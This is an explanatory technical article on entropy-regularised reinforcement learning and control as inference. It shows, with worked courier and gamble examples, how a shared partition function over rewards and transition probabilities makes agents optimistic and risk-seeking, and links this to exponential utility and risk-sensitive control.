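# Risk-seeking behaviour in entropy-regularised reinforcement learning when rewards and transition probabilities share one partition function

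## What is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, and what is a partition function?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent acts, an environment responds with a new situation and a numerical reward, and the agent looks for the way of acting that collects the most reward. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds a second aim, so the agent gives up some reward to keep its actions random, or at least close to some default behaviour. The compromise has an exact solution, in which each action gets a weight that grows exponentially with its value. The sum of those weights is called a partition function, a term from statistical physics. Some derivations also include the environment's randomness in that sum, which changes how the agent treats risk.

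### Markov decision processes

The usual model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after that action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a courier on a river bank has a parcel to deliver and can take one of two actions, bridge or ferry. The bridge always leads to a late delivery, with a reward of 1. The ferry sails half the time, which leads to an early delivery and a reward of 4. Otherwise it stays in port and the reward is 0. The four states are "bank", "late", "early" and "stranded". The transition probabilities are 1 for bridge to late, and ½ each for ferry to early and ferry to stranded.

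A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The courier's policy is specified by the probability p of taking the ferry. The return is the total reward over one run. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Q is 1 for the bridge and ½·4 + ½·0 = 2 for the ferry, so the value of the bank is (1 − p)·1 + p·2 = 1 + p.

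In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent should pick the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). For the courier, that means always taking the ferry (p = 1). More generally, when the agent can see the full state, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so the agent has no reason to randomise unless the objective changes.

### The entropy-regularised objective

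The entropy of a policy at a state measures how random its actions are:

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

It is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, log k, when all k actions are equally likely. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a policy lies from a chosen reference policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a)/π₀(a)]

The KL divergence between a policy and the reference policy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. If the courier's reference policy takes the ferry with probability one half, a policy of always taking the ferry has a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69.

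The entropy-regularised agent maximises expected return minus a charge for that distance:

E[ Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) − (1/β) KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π₀(·|sₜ)) ]

The number β is the inverse temperature. When β is large, the penalty for departing from the reference policy is small, so the agent mainly maximises reward. As β approaches zero, the penalty grows and the agent stays close to the reference policy.

Papers use different symbols for the temperature. Several of the most recent ones write it as β, whereas it is 1/β in the notation used here, and others call it α or τ. The size of β is also meaningful only once the units of reward are fixed. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that we can infer only the product of β and the reward scale from observed choices. If we express the courier's pay in cents instead of dollars and divide β by 100, the courier behaves exactly the same.

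Many papers use an entropy bonus, (1/β)H(π), in place of the KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy over k actions, KL(π‖π₀) = log k − H(π), so the two differ by a constant and usually give the same policy. They can give different policies when some states offer more actions than others, as in a small decision tree from *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (Rahme and Adams, 2019). The first of three opening moves leads to a state with two onward moves, both worth 1. The second leads to a single onward move worth 1, and the third to a single move worth 0. As β grows, the paper's policy, which matches the entropy-bonus policy here, approaches probabilities of ⅔, ⅓ and 0 for the opening moves, because two of the three paths worth 1 start with the first move. A KL penalty against a uniform reference policy in each state instead gives ½, ½ and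 0.

### Solving a single decision

With only one decision to make, the problem has a closed-form answer, and the exponentials come out of the algebra. Give each action the weight π₀(a) exp(βQ(a)) and add the weights up:

Z = Σₐ π₀(a) exp(βQ(a))

This Z is the one-step partition function. Dividing each weight by Z gives a proper probability distribution, g(a) = π₀(a) exp(βQ(a))/Z. Now take logarithms and solve for Q:

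Q(a) = (1/β) log [g(a)/π₀(a)] + (1/β) log Z

Put this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π‖g)

Only the last term on the right depends on π. It is zero when π = g and negative for every other policy, so g is the unique best policy and (1/β) log Z is the best achievable score. The proof uses no calculus, only the fact that KL divergence cannot be negative. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result similarly and notes how often different fields have found it. Physicists call g a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and reinforcement learning researchers call it a softmax policy. Control theorists reached the same form in the 2000s, and researchers fine-tuning language models later rediscovered it largely independently.

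For the courier, with a fair coin as the reference policy, the numbers are:

| | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of bridge, ½exp(β·1) | 1.36 | about 11,000 |
| Weight of ferry, ½exp(β·2) | 3.69 | about 243 million |
| Probability of ferry | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| Expected reward | 1.731 | 1.99995 |
| KL charge, (1/β)KL | 0.111 | 0.069 |
| Best score, (1/β) log Z | 1.620 | 1.931 |

At β = 1 the courier takes the bridge about one time in four, although the bridge is worth half as much as the ferry. At β = 10 the odds in favour of the ferry are about 22,000 to 1. The policy is then nearly as far as possible from choosing the two routes with equal probability, but the penalty per unit of distance is a tenth of what it was at β = 1.

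The bottom row is the log-sum-exp value, often called a soft maximum. It approaches 2, the larger of the two action values, as β grows, and 1.5, their plain average, as β shrinks towards zero. With an entropy bonus, the soft maximum is above the true maximum instead of below it, by at most (log k)/β. For the courier at β = 1, the soft maximum with this bonus would be 2.313.

The randomness lowers the courier's actual earnings, which average 1.731 at β = 1, compared with 2 from always taking the ferry. Pitis proves that, when later rewards are discounted, raising β never lowers the actual expected return of the optimal regularised policy, and that the shortfall approaches zero as β goes to infinity.

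### The soft Bellman equation

Most problems have more than one decision, and the value of an action then depends on what the agent will do later. The standard way to handle this is to work backwards from the end, using a recursion named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The entropy-regularised version is the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

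V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a))

The second line applies the one-step solution above to every state. The agent's policy is again proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a)). Many versions multiply V(s′) by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Leaving out γ loses nothing essential, because discounting is equivalent to giving every step a fixed chance of ending the run.

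One line takes a soft maximum over actions, which favours the best option more strongly as β rises. The other takes an ordinary average over next states, without β, so the ferry's two outcomes, 4 and 0, average to 2 in Q whether β is 1 or 10. This difference makes sense because the courier chooses between the bridge and the ferry but does not control whether the ferry sails. Pitis calls these choice and chance, and derives the soft Bellman equation from axioms that apply ordinary expected-utility reasoning only to chance, with separate conditions for choice.

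In *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) write the objective's penalty as a KL divergence between two distributions over trajectories, one from the agent's policy and the other from the reference policy. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in a run. Both distributions contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel, so the objective penalises the agent only for choosing actions differently from the reference policy.

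Rosas and colleagues also show that the two operations belong to one family. For any random quantity X, consider

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)]

As β goes to zero, this becomes the ordinary average of X, and as β goes to infinity, it becomes the largest value X can take. The soft Bellman equation uses a positive β for actions and the zero limit for next states, which appears to be a setting one could change.

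### Control as inference

A second route to the same exponentials starts from probability theory. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account. Take a probabilistic model of trajectories in which actions come from the reference policy and next states from the transition probabilities. Rewards play no part in it yet. To bring them in, add a yes-or-no variable Oₜ at every step, the optimality variable, with

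P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ,aₜ) ∝ exp(βr(sₜ,aₜ))

Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward makes this a valid probability, because no reward is then above zero. The exponential form is a modelling choice, made so that the resulting policy matches that of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. In control as inference, we then suppose that every Oₜ is 1, meaning that every step was "optimal", and calculate how likely the agent is to have taken each action, given its current state. The agent uses this distribution over actions as its policy.

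This is easiest to check if the ferry always sails and always pays 2. Subtracting 2 from both payments leaves −1 for the bridge and 0 for the ferry. At β = 1, the bridge delivery then counts as optimal with probability exp(−1) = 0.368, and the ferry delivery with probability 1. The coin-flip reference policy makes both actions equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives the ferry a probability of 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.731, as in the table.

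The agreement holds for longer problems too, as long as every action has a certain result. Conditioning on optimality weights each trajectory by its probability under the reference policy times exp(β × total reward), and the sum of these weights over all trajectories is a partition function for the whole problem. Write Z(s) for the sum over trajectories that start in state s. Splitting off the first step gives

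Z(s) = Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(βr(s,a)) Z(s′)

where s′ is the one state that action a leads to. Set V(s) = (1/β) log Z(s) and this is the soft Bellman equation again. Rahme and Adams build their partition function in the same way, though without the reference policy and with a penalty on the length of trajectories. They stress a practical attraction: the recursion is linear in Z, while the usual Bellman equations are not linear in V.

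Another reason to treat choosing actions as inference is that the many existing approximate inference methods then become candidate learning algorithms. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, can be understood this way. The entropy term also makes the agent explore without a separate exploration rule, although Rawat (2026) cautions in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that this exploration is undirected, meaning that it spreads probability across actions instead of targeting what the agent is unsure about.

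Entropy regularisation was also attractive for learning from demonstrations. A courier who takes the bridge on a quarter of all days and the ferry on the rest cannot be a strict maximiser with a fixed preference for the ferry. The exponential policy can explain these choices, and it implies that the ferry is worth about 1.1/β more to the courier than the bridge. The same model can therefore be used to predict behaviour from rewards or to infer rewards from behaviour.

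The KL-regularised form is now common in training language models, where the reference policy is typically an earlier version of the same model. For example, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses the older copy of the model that generated the training data as the reference, and its method starts from the one-step solution above.

If the ferry again sails only half the time, whether the courier's run counts as optimal depends on both the choice of crossing and whether the ferry sails. A sum over all trajectories includes both. The soft Bellman equation treats them separately, taking a soft maximum over the courier's choices and a plain average over whether the ferry sails. What happens if the same exponential sum covers next states as well as actions?

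## Why does sharing one partition function make an agent count on lucky transitions?

The courier's problem has only three trajectories, so we can write out the whole sum. The courier takes the bridge, chooses the ferry and it sails, or chooses the ferry and it stays in port. Under the coin-flip reference policy, these have probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, and the courier earns 1, 4 and 0. Each trajectory's weight is its probability times exp(β × payment). At β = 1 the weights are 1.36, 13.65 and 0.25, which add up to 15.26.

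The two ferry trajectories hold 91% of that total, so a courier who chooses crossings in proportion to the weights takes the ferry with probability 0.91, up from 0.73 under the soft Bellman equation. The probability rises because the trajectory in which the ferry sails has 98% of the two trajectories' combined weight. In effect, the courier plans as if the ferry sails on 98% of days, when it actually sails on half.

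This does no harm here because the ferry was the better crossing anyway, and the courier's average pay even rises from 1.73 to 1.91. But the courier would lean towards the ferry almost exactly as much if missing it were catastrophic.

### Factoring the trajectory sum

For a general problem, write τ for a trajectory, R(τ) for its total reward and p₀(τ) for its probability when the agent follows the reference policy. From a fixed starting state, the shared partition function is

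Z = Σ p₀(τ) exp(βR(τ)), summed over all trajectories τ

p₀(τ) = Πₜ π₀(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

The formula multiplies the reference policy by the transition probabilities and does not distinguish the factor the agent controls from the one it does not.

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so adding them up one by one is hopeless for anything much bigger than the courier's problem. Levine works backwards from the last step instead, using quantities known as backward messages. The message for a state and action is the probability that every step from there to the end will count as optimal. At the last step it is just exp(βr(s,a)), once we have shifted the rewards so that none is above zero. At any earlier step, it is the same factor times the average message of the next states:

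Z(s,a) = exp(βr(s,a)) Σ P(s′|s,a) Z(s′), summed over next states s′

Z(s) = Σₐ π₀(a|s) Z(s,a)

Both lines take plain weighted averages of Z, one over next states and one over actions. The asymmetry of the soft Bellman equation has disappeared. To see what that does to values, set Q(s,a) = (1/β) log Z(s,a) and V(s) = (1/β) log Z(s), and take logarithms:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/β) log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(βV(s′))

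V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a))

The line for V is unchanged. The line for Q is the optimistic backup, where a "backup" is a step that carries values from later states back to earlier ones. The soft Bellman equation averages V(s′), while the optimistic backup averages exp(βV(s′)) and then takes the logarithm. Because the exponential curves upwards, high values raise that average more than low values lower it, so the result is never below the ordinary average. For the ferry at β = 1, the result is 3.33, compared with an ordinary average of 2. Some researchers choose this form of objective deliberately. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026), a positive β makes the agent seek risk.

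Rahme and Adams derive the same recursion in a different way. They start with their linear recursion for deterministic problems and average its right-hand side over the possible next states, which keeps the equation linear in Z. They present this as a first attempt, then move to a different construction because the averaged recursion encourages the agent to bet on unlikely transitions.

More accurate computation would not remove the optimism, which Rawat describes as an artifact of exact inference, because the derivation above uses no approximation. The calculation correctly infers what the agent probably did, given that the run went well, but the agent needs to know which action is likely to make a run go well. The two answers are the same when only the agent's choices affect the outcome. They differ when luck affects it too, because a run that went well is evidence of good luck as well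 as good choices.

### Tilted transition probabilities

The weights in the sum also tell us what sort of world the agent is planning for. Given that every step was optimal, the probability that the agent in state s took action a and landed in s′ is

π₀(a|s) P(s′|s,a) exp(βr(s,a)) Z(s′) / Z(s)

This splits exactly into a probability for the action and a probability for the next state:

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a)) / exp(βV(s))

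P\*(s′|s,a) = P(s′|s,a) exp(βV(s′)) / Σ P(s″|s,a) exp(βV(s″)), with the sum over all next states s″

The agent can choose actions according to π, but it can't make transitions follow the tilted probabilities P\*, because the environment draws the next state from P after each action. The agent therefore has to use a policy that is right for P\* in an environment where transitions follow P.

In *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory*, Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023) picture the tilting in terms of runs that can end early. They shift the rewards so that the largest is zero, then suppose that after each step the run ends early with probability 1 − exp(βr). A run in which every step was optimal is one that survived to the end. Survivors are very rare in long problems, so they can use methods that physicists developed for processes conditioned on rare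 events.

Suppose the courier makes 1,000 runs under the coin-flip policy, at β = 1. After we subtract 4 from every payment, runs where the ferry sails always survive, bridge runs survive with probability exp(−3), and stranded runs survive with probability exp(−4). About 25 of the 500 bridge runs survive, along with all 250 runs in which the ferry sailed and about 5 of the 250 in which it did not. Among the surviving runs, 91% took the ferry, and it sailed in nearly all of those. The agent's policy copies the survivors' choices, but the ferry still sails only half the time, so the agent can't expect the survivors' results.

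### What the agent thinks luck costs

The optimistic backup takes into account that good outcomes can be improbable, but in an odd way.

The previous section showed that (1/β) log Σ π₀ exp(βQ) is the best achievable value of expected Q minus a KL charge. The algebra behind that result works for any probability distribution, whether or not the agent controls it. Rosas and colleagues apply it to next states, which gives

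(1/β) log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(βV(s′)) = max over q of { Σ q(s′) V(s′) − (1/β) KL(q‖P) }

where q is any distribution over next states, and the best q is P\*. So the agent values an action as if it could swap the real transition probabilities for any others it liked, at a charge of (1/β) times the KL divergence from the real ones. Levine describes the problem in the same terms: the derivation amounts to assuming that the agent controls the environment as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from how the environment really behaves. An agent with even a little of that control would use it to remove the bad outcomes of risky actions.

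Suppose the agent wants to make one particular outcome certain, and the outcome's real probability is p. Putting all of q on that outcome gives a KL divergence of log(1/p), so the fee is

(1/β) log(1/p)

At β = 1, the penalty for treating an outcome as certain is 0.69 for a coin flip, 2.30 for a one-in-ten chance, and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million chance. The action is always worth at least the value of the outcome minus this penalty. It can be worth slightly more, because assuming less than full certainty sometimes gives a higher value after the penalty. The courier, for instance, assumes a 98.2% chance of sailing, which carries a penalty of 0.60 instead of the 0.69 for certainty.

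These penalties are far too small for large rewards. An ordinary expected value multiplies a reward by its probability, while the optimistic backup in effect subtracts the logarithm of the odds against it. For a one-in-a-million chance of a reward of 1,000, and zero otherwise, the expected value is 0.001, but the optimistic backup at β = 1 gives about 986.

The fee takes this form because of how the trajectory sum treats probability. The logarithm of a trajectory's weight is

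βR(τ) + Σₜ log π₀(aₜ|sₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

so one unit of log probability trades against 1/β units of reward, wherever the probability came from. Rahme and Adams put it that the sum places rewards and transition probabilities "on an equal footing", and that the agent therefore believes it can choose any available transition if it pays the price in log probability. Departing from the reference policy has a price of the same kind. To take for certain an action that has a reference probability of ½ costs 0.69 at β = 1, the same as making a fair coin land heads. When the agent pays for the action, it gets the action. When it pays for heads, it still gets a fair coin.

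### How large the over-valuation is

Subtract the ordinary average from the optimistic valuation, holding the later values V(s′) fixed. The difference is exactly

(1/β) log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(βV(s′)) − Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) = (1/β) KL(P‖P\*)

The proof uses the definition of P\*, which gives log [P(s′|s,a)/P\*(s′|s,a)] = log Σ P exp(βV) − βV(s′). Averaging this over the real next states and dividing by β gives the left-hand side.

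The penalty the agent accounts for is (1/β) KL(P\*‖P), an average over the tilted transition probabilities P\*. The over-valuation is (1/β) KL(P‖P\*), an average over the real probabilities P, and it can be much larger. In the ferry example, the penalty is 0.60 and the over-valuation is 1.33. The over-valuation becomes very large when P\* gives almost no probability to an outcome that happens often.

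Over multiple steps, the errors add up. The optimistic backup is equivalent to the soft Bellman equation with an imaginary extra reward of (1/β) KL(P‖P\*) for each action. The agent's estimate V(s) therefore exceeds its policy's actual expected return, minus the KL penalty on its actions, by the expected sum of these imaginary rewards under the real transition probabilities.

If an action has only one possible result, reweighting leaves its probability at 1. Then P\* equals P, the over-valuation is zero, and the optimistic backup becomes r(s,a) + V(s′), as in the soft Bellman equation. This is why control as inference and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning agreed exactly in the previous section, where every action had only one possible result.

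The two backups agree whenever all possible next states have the same value, because exp(βV(s′)) is then the same for each of them and the reweighting changes nothing. Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in a follow-up paper, *Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2023), when they state that the backups are equivalent only for deterministic transitions. The agent misjudges randomness that leads to better or worse states. Wind that pushes it around an open field is harmless, but beside a cliff, as in the paper's test maze, the optimistic agent underestimates how often it will fall.

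### A bad gamble, worked in full

The ferry was worth taking. To see the flaw do real damage, give the agent a choice between a safe action that always pays 2 and a risky action that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The average payment from the risky action is 0.1·10 − 0.9·10 = −8, so it is worse than the safe action by 10. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1. There are again three trajectories:

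| Trajectory | Probability under reference policy | Reward | Weight | Share of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 2 | 3.69 | 0.0033 |
| Risky, win | 0.05 | 10 | 1,101 | 0.9967 |
| Risky, lose | 0.45 | −10 | 0.00002 | 0.00000002 |

The winning trajectory has almost all of the weight, although it is the least likely of the three. The optimistic backup values the risky action at

log(0.1·exp(10) + 0.9·exp(−10)) ≈ 7.70

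which is the prize of 10 minus the fee of 2.30 for a one-in-ten chance. Since 7.70 is well above 2, the agent takes the gamble with probability 1/(1 + exp(2 − 7.70)), or about 0.997.

In the tilted world, the probability of losing is about 1 in 54 million. If the agent predicts its reward using those probabilities, it expects 0.997·10 + 0.003·2, or about 9.97. It actually receives 0.997·(−8) + 0.003·2, or about −7.97, on average. For the risky action alone, the over-valuation (1/β) KL(P‖P\*) is 15.70, which raises the action's value from −8 to 7.70. By contrast, an agent using the soft Bellman equation values the gamble at −8 and takes it about once in 22,000 tries.

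The size of the loss has almost no effect on the agent's decision. Changing the losing reward from −10 to −1,000 lowers the true average from −8 to −899, but it moves the optimistic valuation by less than a ten-millionth because the losing trajectory's weight was already close to zero. Levine warns that policies of this kind can have disastrously bad outcomes, and in this gamble the disastrous outcome is also the most likely one.

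The valuation also depends on how the modeller represents the gamble. The calculation above treats winning and losing as separate end states with different rewards. If the modeller instead gave the risky action a single reward of −8, its average payment, the spread of outcomes would not enter the exponential, and the agent would behave like the soft Bellman agent. The two descriptions lead to opposite decisions with a shared partition function, although they are interchangeable in ordinary reinforcement learning, where only the average matters.

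### Why a larger β makes it worse

The agent behaves badly at β = 1, but that choice of temperature was arbitrary. The table therefore shows the same gamble at several values of β, with the soft Bellman agent for comparison.

| β | Optimistic value of the gamble | Probability of gambling | Average reward | Average reward, soft Bellman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5.06 | 0.330 | −1.30 | −0.69 |
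| 0.284 | 2.00 | 0.500 | −3.00 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 5.40 | 0.845 | −6.45 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 7.70 | 0.997 | −7.97 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 9.77 | 1.000 | −8.00 | 2.00 |

When β is close to zero, both agents nearly ignore rewards and choose at random, averaging −3. Raising β a little improves both agents' results. The optimistic agent does best at about β = 0.13, where it still gambles 32% of the time and averages −1.21, although the safe action guarantees 2. Its results get worse as β increases further. Near β = 0.284, it begins to value the gamble more than the safe action, and larger values of β make it more certain to gamble.

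By contrast, the soft Bellman agent's average reward climbs steadily towards 2 as β rises, in line with the result Pitis proved. This is the usual reason for wanting a large β. Someone who saw the optimistic agent gamble half the time at β = 0.284, and blamed this on too much randomness in its actions, might well raise β to fix it, which would make the agent gamble nearly every time.

The penalty for counting on an outcome with probability p is (1/β) log(1/p), which shrinks as β rises. For a prize with a one-in-a-million chance, it falls from 13.8 at β = 1 to 0.14 at β = 100. Raising β therefore never lowers the agent's valuation of an action. As β goes to infinity, the penalty tends to zero for every outcome with a probability above zero, so the valuation tends to the value of the best possible outcome, which is 10 for the gamble.

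The same limit is desirable when transitions are deterministic. Rahme and Adams show that for such problems, as β grows, (1/β) log Z approaches the highest total reward of any trajectory and the policy approaches an optimal one. The agent can follow the best trajectory by choosing the right actions. With uncertain transitions, (1/β) log Z still approaches the highest total reward of any possible trajectory. The agent still chooses the actions for that trajectory, even though completing it may depend on a long run of good luck.

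No value of β is safe in general either, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If we divide the rewards in the gamble by ten, so that the safe action gives 0.2 and the risky one gives 1 or −1, an agent with β = 1 takes the gamble 33% of the time, compared with 99.7% with the original rewards. A single problem can contain both small and large gambles, and an agent with one fixed β will be most over-optimistic about the large ones.

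## What objective does such an agent maximise?

The 10/−10 gamble is a mistake for an agent maximising average reward, but it is much better than the safe action if the objective is the average of exp(β × reward). At β = 1, the average of exp(β × reward) is about 2,203 for the gamble and exp(2), or about 7.4, for the safe action.

This average has a simple meaning in control as inference, where a run with total reward R(τ) counts as optimal at every step with probability proportional to exp(βR(τ)). Write p_π(τ) for the probability of a trajectory under policy π and the real transition probabilities. Then

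P(every step optimal | π) ∝ Σ p_π(τ) exp(βR(τ)) = E_π[exp(βR)]

So the policy that makes optimality most likely also has the highest expected exponential of return. This objective is called exponential utility, and with a positive β it favours risk. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, follow the same steps and conclude that directly maximising the likelihood produces risk-seeking behaviour.

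An agent that maximises the probability of being optimal can favour a risky action, depending on what counts as optimal. If we subtract 10 from every reward in the gamble example, so that none is above zero, then at β = 1 a winning run counts as optimal with probability 1. A safe run, which had a guaranteed reward of 2 before the subtraction, counts as optimal with probability exp(−8), or 0.03%. The gamble therefore has a 10% chance of an optimal run, about 300 times the chance from the safe action.

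### The certainty equivalent

Control theorists were studying this objective decades before control as inference. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, set out to maximise what they called the "certain equivalent reward" of a decision process. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure return that the agent values as highly. To find it, average the utility of the outcomes, then undo the utility function. For exponential utility this gives

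CE(R) = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

This is the formula from the optimistic backup, applied to the whole return instead of the value of the next state. For a positive β, ranking policies by CE is the same as ranking them by E[exp(βR)], because the logarithm preserves order. For a negative β, maximising CE means minimising E[exp(βR)], and the agent avoids risk. Papers differ on the sign convention. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), for example, uses a positive β for risk aversion.

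Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, compare a 5% chance of 1,000 with a sure 50. Both have the same average, but most people prefer the sure 50. The certainty equivalent of the lottery is about 700 with β = 0.01 and about 5 with β = −0.01.

Adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the certainty equivalent. According to the lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility*, only linear and exponential utilities have this property. This is why subtracting 10 from every reward in the gamble did not change the agent's preferences. Multiplying every reward by a constant can change those preferences, which causes problems when rewards are discounted.

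### Mean plus variance, and where that fails

For small β, expanding the exponential and then the logarithm gives

CE(R) ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var(R)

A positive β therefore adds a bonus for variance, and a negative β adds a penalty. (Eysenbach and Levine's version of the expansion leaves out the logarithm and the factor of ½.) The 10/−10 gamble has a mean of −8 and a variance of 100 − 64 = 36. At β = 0.01 the approximation gives −8 + 0.18 = −7.82, and the exact value is −7.81.

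The agent's preference for a gamble depends on more than its variance. For example, reflecting the gamble about its mean gives one that pays −6 with probability 0.9 and −26 with probability 0.1. The mean is still −8 and the variance is still 36, but the rare outcome is now far below the mean instead of far above it.

| β | Mean + (β/2) × variance | Exact, 10/−10 gamble | Exact, reflected gamble |
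|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −7.82 | −7.81 | −7.83 |
| 0.1 | −6.20 | −5.06 | −6.90 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 7.70 | −6.11 |
| 10 | 172.00 | 9.77 | −6.01 |

At β = 0.01 the agent values the two gambles almost equally. At β = 1 it values the original 13.8 higher than its reflection, although their variances are equal. The approximation always gives both gambles the same value, and at β = 10 that value is 172, even though neither can pay more than 10.

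The expansion leaves out the higher moments. Its next term is β²/6 times the third central moment, which measures lopsidedness and is +576 for the original gamble and −576 for the reflected one. As Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out, the exponential depends on every moment. Variance is a fair summary only when β times the spread of the returns is well below 1. The spread here is 20, so the product is 0.2 at β = 0.01 but 2 at β = 0.1. At larger β, the best outcome and its probability matter far more than the variance.

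### Helpful and hostile nature

The previous section showed that the optimistic backup values an action as if the agent could change the transition probabilities for a KL fee. The same identity holds for the whole return. For a deterministic policy π and a positive β,

CE(R) = max over q of { E_q[R] − (1/β) KL(q‖p_π) }

where q is a distribution over trajectories. The policy fixes the actions, so q can differ from p_π only in the transitions. Control theorists often describe q as the choice of a second player called nature. With a positive β, nature is helpful: it shifts the transitions in the agent's favour and pays the fee out of their joint reward.

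Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, give the corresponding formula for a negative β. The maximum becomes a minimum:

CE(R) = min over q of { E_q[R] + (1/|β|) KL(q‖p_π) }

When β is negative, the agent values each choice as if bad outcomes were more likely, and a penalty limits how far the probabilities can shift. At β = −1, the ferry's chance of sailing falls from 50% to 1.8% in this calculation, and the courier values the ferry at 0.675. At β = 1, where the probabilities shift toward good outcomes, the value was 3.33. The bridge is worth 1 in both cases, so the risk-averse courier takes the bridge.

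Both players appear in early work on linear systems with quadratic costs. In *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, Jacobson (1973) solved two such problems with exponential criteria and showed that the controllers match the solutions of a cooperative and a noncooperative game. Whittle (1981) generalised the results in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, using a single number to set the degree of risk aversion.

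*Risk Sensitive Utility* includes a one-step example of this kind. An object is a distance x from its target. A controller moves it by u towards the target, and then random noise w, with mean 0, moves it again. If the noise has variance 1, one version of the cost is

½u² + ½(x − u + w)²

A controller that minimises the average cost chooses u = x/2, however noisy the system is. Under the exponential criterion, the best choice depends on the noise, and it falls to x/3 when the reward is minus the cost and β = 1. This controller seeks risk by doing too little, as if the noise will move the object another x/3 towards the target and leave x/3 to go. The real noise has no preferred direction, so on average 2x/3 remains.

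At β = −½, the controller moves the object by 2x/3, as if nature will push it back by x/3. At β = −1, the expected exponential of the cost is infinite for every u, so the criterion can no longer rank the controller's options. According to the notes, Whittle calls this kind of failure "neurotic breakdown".

Hostile nature also links risk aversion to robustness, meaning good performance when the model is wrong. The minimum above is no larger than the expression in braces for any particular q, so for every q

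E_q[R] ≥ CE(R) − (1/|β|) KL(q‖p_π)

If the real transition probabilities differ from the model's, the KL divergence between them limits how far the average return can fall below the risk-averse certainty equivalent. If nature is instead assumed to help the agent, the inequality reverses and gives an upper bound on the average return, which does not protect against low returns. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* traces this interpretation of risk sensitivity in economics to work by Hansen and colleagues in 1999.

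A modeller can also set a fixed limit on nature's KL divergence instead of penalising each unit of it. Bhole and colleagues describe risk-averse control as a soft version of that constrained problem, with the penalty coefficient set in advance instead of calculated from the limit.

### Conditioning once and conditioning repeatedly

The agent of the previous section randomises, but a deterministic policy can always maximise exponential utility, so exponential utility does not fully describe that agent. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) gives the standard recursion, which uses the optimistic backup for next states and then takes the action with the highest Q, without a reference policy.

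The agent that conditions on optimality starts from a reference policy and stays tied to it. Its objective, as Bhole and colleagues show, is to choose a policy π and transition probabilities q together to maximise

E[R] − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀) − (1/β) KL(q‖P)

with both the expectation and the KL charges taken over runs that follow π and q. The maximum is (1/β) log Z, where Z is the shared partition function. So this agent is seeking risk and paying to depart from its reference policy at the same time.

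We can reduce the dependence on the reference policy by repeating the calculation: we condition on optimality, adopt the resulting policy as the new reference policy, and condition again. Statisticians call this expectation-maximisation. The expectation step infers which trajectories the agent probably followed, given that every time step was optimal, and the maximisation step fits a new policy to them. Reward-weighted regression, a learning method, does much the same with sampled trajectories.

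For a single decision, repeating the step never lowers the probability of optimality. Let w(a) be the average of exp(βR) after action a. Each repetition multiplies each action's probability by w(a) and rescales, which changes the average of w from E[w] to E[w²]/E[w]. Since E[w²] is never less than E[w]², the average cannot fall. It stops rising only when all actions with nonzero probability have equal w.

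The table follows the 10/−10 gamble against the safe reward of 2, starting from a coin flip.

| Rounds of conditioning | Probability of gambling, β = 0.1 | Probability of gambling, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.330 | 0.530 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.768 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.997 |
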